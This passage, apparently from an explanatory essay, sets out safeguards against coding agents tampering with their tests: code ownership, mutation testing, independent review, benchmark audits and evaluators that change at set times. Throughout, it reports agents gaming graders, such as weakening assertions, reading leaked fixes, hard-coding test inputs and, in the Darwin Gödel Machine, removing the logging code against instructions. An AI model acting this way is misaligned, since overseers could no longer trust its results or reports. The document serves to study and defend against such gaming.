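Futuremark and the West Virginia researchers both changed something that should have had little effect on an honest result. A software team can do the same by giving the program new inputs of the same kind, renaming the test files or running the tests in a different order. If the score falls sharply, someone should find out why. The team needs to keep changing the variations, or the agent can tune its code to them.

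Measurements from real use are harder to game. If an agent reports that it has made a website 20% faster, the team can give the new version to a random half of visitors and compare their loading times with those of the other half. This takes longer than a benchmark and gives noisier results, just as traffic and hills affect a road test. An allowance for measurement error, like Europe's, is a sensible response to that noise if the team sets it before seeing the result.

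Publishing the full configuration lets other people repeat a test and find the affected results if a problem emerges later. Each SPEC result lists its compiler version, which made it possible to identify the scores that needed a warning. For a coding agent, the equivalent is a record of the model, instructions, tools, test settings and number of attempts, along with the result of every test. Mashey adds that individual results are useful to a buyer who may care about only one kind of program. Individual results also make a suspicious gain on one test easier to spot.

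### Approval from someone other than the author

Software teams also divide responsibilities so that the author of a change cannot alter its tests alone. One way is code ownership, in which a project lists the people responsible for each file or folder. GitHub keeps this list in a file called `CODEOWNERS`, and a team can require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change to the files it covers. If a testing specialist owns the test folder, an agent cannot merge a weakened test without the specialist's approval, even if a colleague has approved the product code. The list should also cover the test settings, the continuous integration files, the golden files and `CODEOWNERS` itself.

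These rules work through protected branches, which can reject direct changes and require both passing tests and approvals before a merge. An agent then can't bypass the pull request unless it has an administrator's credentials and the rules exempt administrators. A required check can still become meaningless if the pull request changes what the check runs. If approvals remain valid after new commits, an agent can get a harmless change approved and then add a test edit. GitHub has a setting that cancels approvals when someone pushes new commits.

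GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests. But if an agent opens one from its own account, the developer who gave it the task may be able to approve it. That developer may be keen to finish and may have read only the agent's summary. A team can avoid this by requiring approval from someone who did not direct the work.

An owner can still approve out of habit. Someone who receives 40 requests a day and has found nothing wrong in the last 200 will probably look less carefully at the next one. At the company He and colleagues studied, code also got less review as its volume grew. Teams can reduce the load by requesting an owner's approval only when a change touches the grader, and by highlighting removed assertions, new skip markers and changed thresholds. They can also occasionally submit a deliberately wrong test edit to see whether the owner notices.

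Another rule requires test edits to go in a separate pull request, where they are simpler to review and harder to miss. A reviewer could easily overlook an expected price changing from 45 to 50 among 600 lines of new code. Anthropic gave similar advice in 2025 to users of its coding agent, Claude Code, suggesting that they write and commit the tests first, then tell the agent not to change them while it writes the code. The agent may ignore that instruction, but the earlier commit makes any later edit easy to find.

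The separation fails if the reviewer approves the test edit merely because the code change needs it. It is also awkward when someone renames a function, because the old tests fail with the new code and the new tests fail with the old code. In that case, the team can review the two changes separately and merge them together.

### Independent verification

In fields such as aerospace, a separate team may verify the software. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes three kinds of independence. A technically independent team does its own analysis instead of relying on the developers'. A managerially independent team chooses what to test and when, and a financially independent team has a budget that the developers do not control.

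Technical independence helps catch misunderstandings. Suppose a shop must charge tax on goods but not on delivery, and an agent misreads the request and taxes both. If the same agent writes the tests, its tests will check for the wrong total. If it also reviews the change, it will probably find that the code and tests agree. Re-scoring would not help if no earlier test covered delivery. Someone who worked out the expected total from the original request would have a good chance of finding the error.

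A second AI agent reviewing the work provides some independence, but less if it uses the same model or reads the first agent's explanation. AI reviewers did well on the short programs in Vaid's experiment but missed many cheats on the larger projects in ImpossibleBench, in one case because the reviewer accepted the agent's explanation. A reviewer should therefore see the request and the diff before the explanation. A different model may catch different mistakes, but a person still needs to check a sample of its approvals.

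Independent teams cost more, may know less about the product, and can misread an ambiguous specification as easily as the developers can. If the development manager can overrule a team's findings to meet a deadline, the team's independence is mostly technical.

Little direct evidence shows that any of these arrangements reduces test tampering. The support for them comes mostly from older engineering experience and from experiments with related safeguards, such as the read-only tests in ImpossibleBench.

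### Thresholds that may only tighten

Some teams also use a ratchet, an automatic check that lets a quality limit become stricter but not looser. If a change reduces a project's linter warnings from 40 to 35, 35 becomes the new maximum. An agent then can't hide new warnings by regenerating the baseline. Europe's road-test limits tightened similarly, although regulators decided each step.

A poorly chosen ratchet can reject good changes. For example, deleting well-tested old code lowers the coverage percentage, so a ratchet on that percentage would reject the deletion. A ratchet on the number of uncovered lines would allow it, because that number stays the same, and would still reject new untested code, which raises the number.

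Strict ratchets are also unsuitable for noisy measurements. If a program usually takes 10 seconds but once finishes in 9.7, the ratchet makes 9.7 the new limit, and most later runs fail even though the code hasn't changed. A team can allow for normal variation and tighten the limit only after repeated measurements. Even then, an agent may satisfy a ratchet without improving anything, for example by adding tests that run code but check nothing.

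### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing, which Fujita and colleagues used to measure snapshot tests, can reveal such empty tests. A tool plants one small fault in each of many copies of the program and counts how many of these mutants the tests catch. Some changes have no effect on the program's behaviour, so no test could catch them. These are equivalent mutants, and the score leaves them out:

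mutation score = caught / (planted − equivalent).

Suppose a shop charges 10 per item and takes 5 off any order of five or more:

```python
def price(quantity):
    total = quantity * 10
    if quantity >= 5:
        total = total - 5
    return total
```

One test asserts that `price(2) == 20`, and another asserts that `price(5) == 45`. An agent loosens the second to `price(5) > 0`. Both versions of the tests pass on this code and run every line of it, so the pass rate and coverage stay at 100%, but the loosened version catches fewer mutants.

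| Planted fault | Original tests | Loosened tests |
|---|---|---|
| `quantity * 10` becomes `quantity + 10` | Caught | Caught |
| `quantity >= 5` becomes `quantity > 5` | Caught | Missed |
| `quantity >= 5` becomes `quantity < 5` | Caught | Caught |
| `total - 5` becomes `total + 5` | Caught | Missed |
| `return total` becomes `return 0` | Caught | Caught |
| `quantity >= 5` becomes `quantity > 4` | Equivalent | Equivalent |

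The last change makes no difference because customers order whole items. The original tests score 5 / (6 − 1) = 100%, and the loosened ones score 3 / (6 − 1) = 60%. With the fourth fault, five items cost 55 instead of 45, but the loosened test still passes because 55 is greater than 0.

To judge an agent's test edits, the team should run both the original and the edited tests on the old code, because mutation testing requires tests that pass before any faults are planted, and the original tests may fail on the agent's code. If the edited tests fail on the old code, someone has to check them against the specification before mutation testing begins.

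Mutation testing finds weak tests more reliably than wrong ones. Suppose the agent removes the discount and changes the expected price from 45 to 50. The new assertion is as exact as the old one, so it could catch every fault planted in the new code, even though the price is wrong. Re-scoring with the original tests would expose the error.

Someone could also raise the mutation score by changing which mutants count. If the agent persuades the team that the two missed mutants are equivalent, the score rises from 60% to 3 / (6 − 3) = 100%. No tool can identify every equivalent mutant, so a person other than the test's author should approve the exclusions.

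Running a one-minute test suite on each of 1,000 mutants takes almost 17 hours on one machine. Teams can save time by planting faults only in the lines that changed and running only the tests that reach those lines. But if an agent edits an old test without changing the code that test checks, the tool also has to plant faults in that code.

No single passing score suits every project. An 80% requirement would fail most of the JavaScript projects that Fujita and colleagues measured. A drop in the score after a test edit is more informative, because both runs use the same project and the same planted faults.

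## When should the grader change, and who should decide?

Mutation testing can show that a test is too weak, but strengthening the test means changing the grader. A team that never changes its grader keeps every mistake in it and continues to test for requirements that no longer apply. Once the best systems pass almost everything, its scores also no longer distinguish between them. The grader therefore has to change sometimes, and the difficulty is preventing the people or agents it grades from changing it in their own favour.

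### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, out of 500, that the o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

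The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they audited, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Tests that reject correct code are probably less common there, since models failed those tasks less often.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail missing from the description. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. For example, one task described a single bug in a SymPy function, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three bugs. Another 5.1% had other faults.

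Passing a task like this can be a sign that the model saw it in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Repairing the 82 tasks would not have changed that.

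OpenAI had a conflict of interest because its own models competed on the benchmark. If it had deleted only the 82 faulty tasks, a model that solved 400 of the 500 tasks and failed all 82 would have gone from 80% to 95.7% without getting any better. OpenAI instead abandoned the whole benchmark, which raised no model's score, and published examples that other people could check.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the advice a few months later. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. An AI-assisted review had found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had found 249.

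### Stronger agents find more holes

Even if nobody edits a test suite, it can become less reliable as agents improve. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had AI models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by trying to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs against the same tests.

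An attack counted as a success if the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix on at least one input. Some of those differences may be harmless. If only inputs described in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attackers also saw the tests and part of the official fix. When Rajan withheld the fix, Sonnet 5.5's rate dropped to 32.0%, so any such rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

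Weak tests do more harm in training, where the model is rewarded for passing them. Rajan examined 873 passing patches from SWE-smith, a public set of agent runs that its creators had used to train a coding model. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes. One patch checked for the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a table. No person checked the reviewer's verdicts, and the true share could be higher because a second AI reviewer was stricter.

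Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for "unearned passes", in which an agent gets full credit without really solving the task. They compared models on 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that every model had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 had deliberately exploited the benchmark on 24% of these tasks, and Claude Fable 5 on 73%. The most common exploit was reading the official fix in the project's history, where it had always been available.

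The rate then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra, on somewhat different sets of tasks. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better behavior, because they did not give every model the same access to the history and the internet.

### Repairing a benchmark

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, chose to repair it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The 480 affected tasks are 66% of the total, more than twice the share OpenAI estimated was broken. But 228 of the repairs changed only the grading set-up or environment. For example, some tasks had run a project's entire test suite when only one part mattered, which caused crashes and timeouts.

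AI agents looked for faults by comparing each task's instruction with its tests and by studying the failures of strong models. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the agents' claims. Their judgment was necessary because 45 of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits did not have the supposed fault.

The engineers required each instruction to mention every behaviour that the hidden tests checked. When an instruction left out a requirement, they added it rather than loosening the test. If the test itself was wrong, they discarded the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix, then wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The repair was accepted only if that solution passed.

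One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but an agent that followed the instruction would report "Sample.app", and no system had ever solved the task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

This approach deals better with tests that reject correct code than with tests that accept wrong code. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, so when they noticed that a task's tests were too weak, they usually discarded the task. They discarded 33 such tasks and repaired one. They also missed some weak tests. Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the repaired benchmark's tasks and got a wrong solution accepted on 23. One of the wrong solutions was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was a security option that blocked only the two inputs used in the tests.

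Ordinary agents may rarely exploit such gaps. Rajan successfully attacked 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks but judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models (0.9%) to be wrong. *TestJack* rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The two audits used different models and runs, and also different rules for deciding that a solution was wrong. A benchmark's maintainers have to choose such a rule before they can count its mistaken passes.

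### Checking the repair

Repairing a grader can introduce new faults. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed the official fix, so they would have rejected correct work. An AI judge rated 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. The first version of the paper relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks as repaired. Later versions correct this figure.

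Rajan now counts a new test only if the official fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. By that standard, 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data have a working test. Dan and colleagues required a blind second solution, which gives some further protection against tests that accept only the official approach.

A repair that blocks a leaked answer needs to be tested with new attempts as well as the recorded exploit. Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and then replayed the exploit recorded for each. In one task, the exploit no longer worked because the repair had removed the official fix from the project's history. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers deleted the copy, no agent in the next set of attempts reached the protected material, and one solved the task honestly.

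Fresh attempts also show whether models can still solve the task. In another case, three models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. They had used different websites, so the repair blocked all internet access. Each model then had three more tries, and only one of the nine attempts succeeded. Three repairs are too few to show how often a fix fails, but the check takes little effort for a single task.

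### Why scores from two versions cannot be subtracted

These cases suggest that before a grader is changed, someone other than the party it grades should prove that it is faulty, preferably by running code that demonstrates the fault. The corrected grader should then get a new version number and be used to grade both the old and the new system.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of which reject every correct solution. The maintainers repair ten of those and discard the other ten, so version 2 has 90 tasks. Two agents each solve eight of the repaired tasks.

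| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 60 of 100 (60%) | 68 of 90 (75.6%) |
| New agent | 58 of 100 (58%) | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

If a company tested its old agent on version 1 and its new one on version 2, it would report a rise from 60% to 73.3%, even though the new agent scores about two points lower than the old one on either version. When the gain is split into the part due to the grader and the part due to the code, the grader's part is larger than the whole gain and the code's part is negative.

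The same mistake would be easy to make with SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI, the best models had reached 80.3% on the original version, and Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on version 2. The tasks, instructions and internet access all changed between the two versions, so the 19-point difference does not measure progress.

Re-running everything is expensive, but maintainers can sometimes avoid it. If only the grading changed, they can grade the stored solutions again. In the original SWE-bench Pro, for example, 44 runs by two models failed because the harness could not install the hidden tests over a data file that the agent had edited, and a better harness can grade the same solutions properly. If the instruction changed, the agent has to try again because it might now write something different. Dan and colleagues advise maintainers to number each version and publish every individual grade,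 which makes both methods easier.

An ordinary software team can use the same rule when a requirement changes. If sales tax rises from 8% to 10%, the person responsible for the invoices approves the new expected totals, and the team runs both the old and new programs on the new tests. The old program should fail them.

Repairing a benchmark can also show that the best models already solve almost all of it. Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks in version 2, and Fable 5.1 did almost as well, so the benchmark can't show which is better. The maintainers selected a harder set of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it doesn't separate the top four systems either. The full set is still useful for comparing weaker models and detecting when a system has got worse.

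### Agents that rewrite themselves

A grader with nothing left to measure is a bigger problem for an agent that uses its score to improve itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes such an agent, based on computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses experiments instead. A coding agent edits its own code, the system tests the new version on a benchmark, and good versions become the starting points for further edits.

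In one experiment, the system tried to stop making false claims about using tools. Language models sometimes write text that looks like tool output, such as passing unit test results, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers inserted special markers whenever a tool actually ran. A marker in the model's own writing meant that the model had imitated a tool call.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that one version of the agent removed the code that logged these markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found nothing, so the version scored highly without solving the problem. Another version scored 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had improved the logging. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see the functions that calculated it.

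The detector stayed the same, but it failed because it depended on records produced by code the agent could edit. Autoresearch has the same weakness. In a self-improving system, the damage can also spread, because later versions are likely to be built from a high-scoring version and inherit its missing markers. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the system ran in a sandbox and kept a trace of every change, which at least makes it possible to find such an edit.

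### Changing the evaluator between periods

Putting the grader out of the agent's reach may be the lesson of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The objection is that a fixed grader limits what the agent can learn. The system keeps a new version only if it scores higher, so once every version passes, the scores give no basis for choosing between them. Iacob and colleagues argue in an essay that the quality of the test limits how far a self-improving agent can improve.

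Their answer is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, named after a theory in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator improve along with the agent, but only at set times:

1. During each period, the evaluator stays frozen and scores every version of the agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that people have marked.
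3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. A tie leaves the current one in place.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

The comparison in step 3 uses a deliberately low estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. For an evaluator with *S* right and *F* wrong answers, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution. An evaluator that got 8 of 10 right counts as about 53% accurate, and one that got 80 of 100 right counts as about 73%, so a rival evaluator can't win through a short run of luck.

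Let *Q* be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor. If every estimate is within *η* of the exact score, then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2*η*.

If estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, one replacement can lose at most 6 points on the anchor. The guarantee does not cover qualities that the anchor does not measure.

Step 4 applies the same rule as benchmark versions because scores from two evaluators are not comparable. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents. Rescoring everything takes many evaluations, so the system doubles the interval between opportunities to change the evaluator. With a budget of *B* evaluations, this limits repeat evaluations to 2*B*, whereas changing the evaluator after every evaluation could require a number that grows with *B*².

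In the headline result, on DeepSWE, the Red Queen system produced a coding agent that passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar system whose evaluator never changed. But there were only 28 held-out tasks, so the agents passed 23 and 21, a difference of two. Even if the better agent solved every task the other did plus two more, chance could easily explain the gap. When two equally good agents differ on two tasks, both tasks favor the same agent half the time. Each system also ran only one search, and another pair of searches could come out differently.

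This experiment also used fixed tests to score the coding agents throughout. The evaluator that changed was an AI code reviewer that gave a second opinion. The result is therefore weak evidence that an extra reviewer helps, and no evidence that a coding agent learns more if its tests change.

The experiments on writing scientific papers better support the idea that a fixed evaluator sets a limit. When the researchers never replaced the AI reviewer, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search. It correctly judged 78% of the papers in the anchor, compared with 91% when the researchers did replace the reviewer.

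For marking mathematical proofs, the advantage is less clear. The full system's marker agreed with human marks 67.3% of the time, against 56.0% for a version without replacements. However, the margins of error overlap, and another control system with a fixed evaluator reached 65.7%. A University of Cambridge news article about the project, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, describes the work as preliminary.

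### How small can the anchor be?

Many tasks have no benchmark, so someone has to build the anchor by hand. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference set of only ten items. Its system builds a metric by combining small detectors, each looking for one kind of flaw in an agent's output. It keeps combinations that agree with the ten references and with the consensus on a larger set of unlabelled outputs. The agent uses the resulting metric to improve its skills, and the metric and the skills then develop together.

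A search that tries many detectors can easily find one that matches ten items by luck. If each item had a yes-or-no answer, a detector guessing at random would match all ten once in 1,024 tries, and a search through 1,000 such detectors would have a 62% chance of finding at least one that did. Zhang and colleagues therefore audit the metric against a second set of references that the search never reads, which applies a held-out test to the grader instead of the code.

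The researchers tested the system on writing code, querying company databases and producing reports. It achieved between 88% and 110% of the improvement that the same agent made when given correct answers or the best available scoring guide. For example, if correct answers raised the agent's score from 50 to 60, using the evolved metric would raise it to between 58.8 and 61. When they removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the anchor, it degenerated into a useless detector.

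The anchor did not stop the agent from learning to game the scoring guide for reports, which a separate AI judge caught. The researchers added one detector to fix this. Another AI judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. That is encouraging, but the scoring guide had already been gamed, and human readers might not share the second judge's preferences.

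### Who controls the anchor

The case for changing the evaluator is strongest when a fixed one has clearly stopped working, as when the AI reviewer accepted every paper. There is at least as strong a case for keeping an anchor, because both systems rely on one and the metric of Zhang and colleagues collapsed without it. Both systems combine the two approaches. The evaluator that guides the agent can change, but something the agent can't influence decides whether the change is an improvement.

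An anchor also has limits. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator can drift if the anchor is poor, and that even a good anchor confines the evaluator to what the anchor already measures. An anchor can also be wrong, like the corrupted contract labels that led an optimiser to delete correct tax rules.

To go beyond the anchor, Iacob and colleagues added a second goal. One AI reviewer had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, so they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, but its accuracy on the anchor fell from 84% to 80%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how good the AI-written papers were, and no human expert had read them. The researchers had chosen the new goal themselves and had no trusted answers to check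 it against.

In a software project, the anchor can be a small set of worked examples that people derive from the requirements and store where the agent cannot read or change them. The agent can propose corrections to any other test. Between releases, the person responsible for the requirement accepts or rejects each proposal. If delivery is taxed in a test the agent proposes but not in a worked example, that person has to look up the tax rules.
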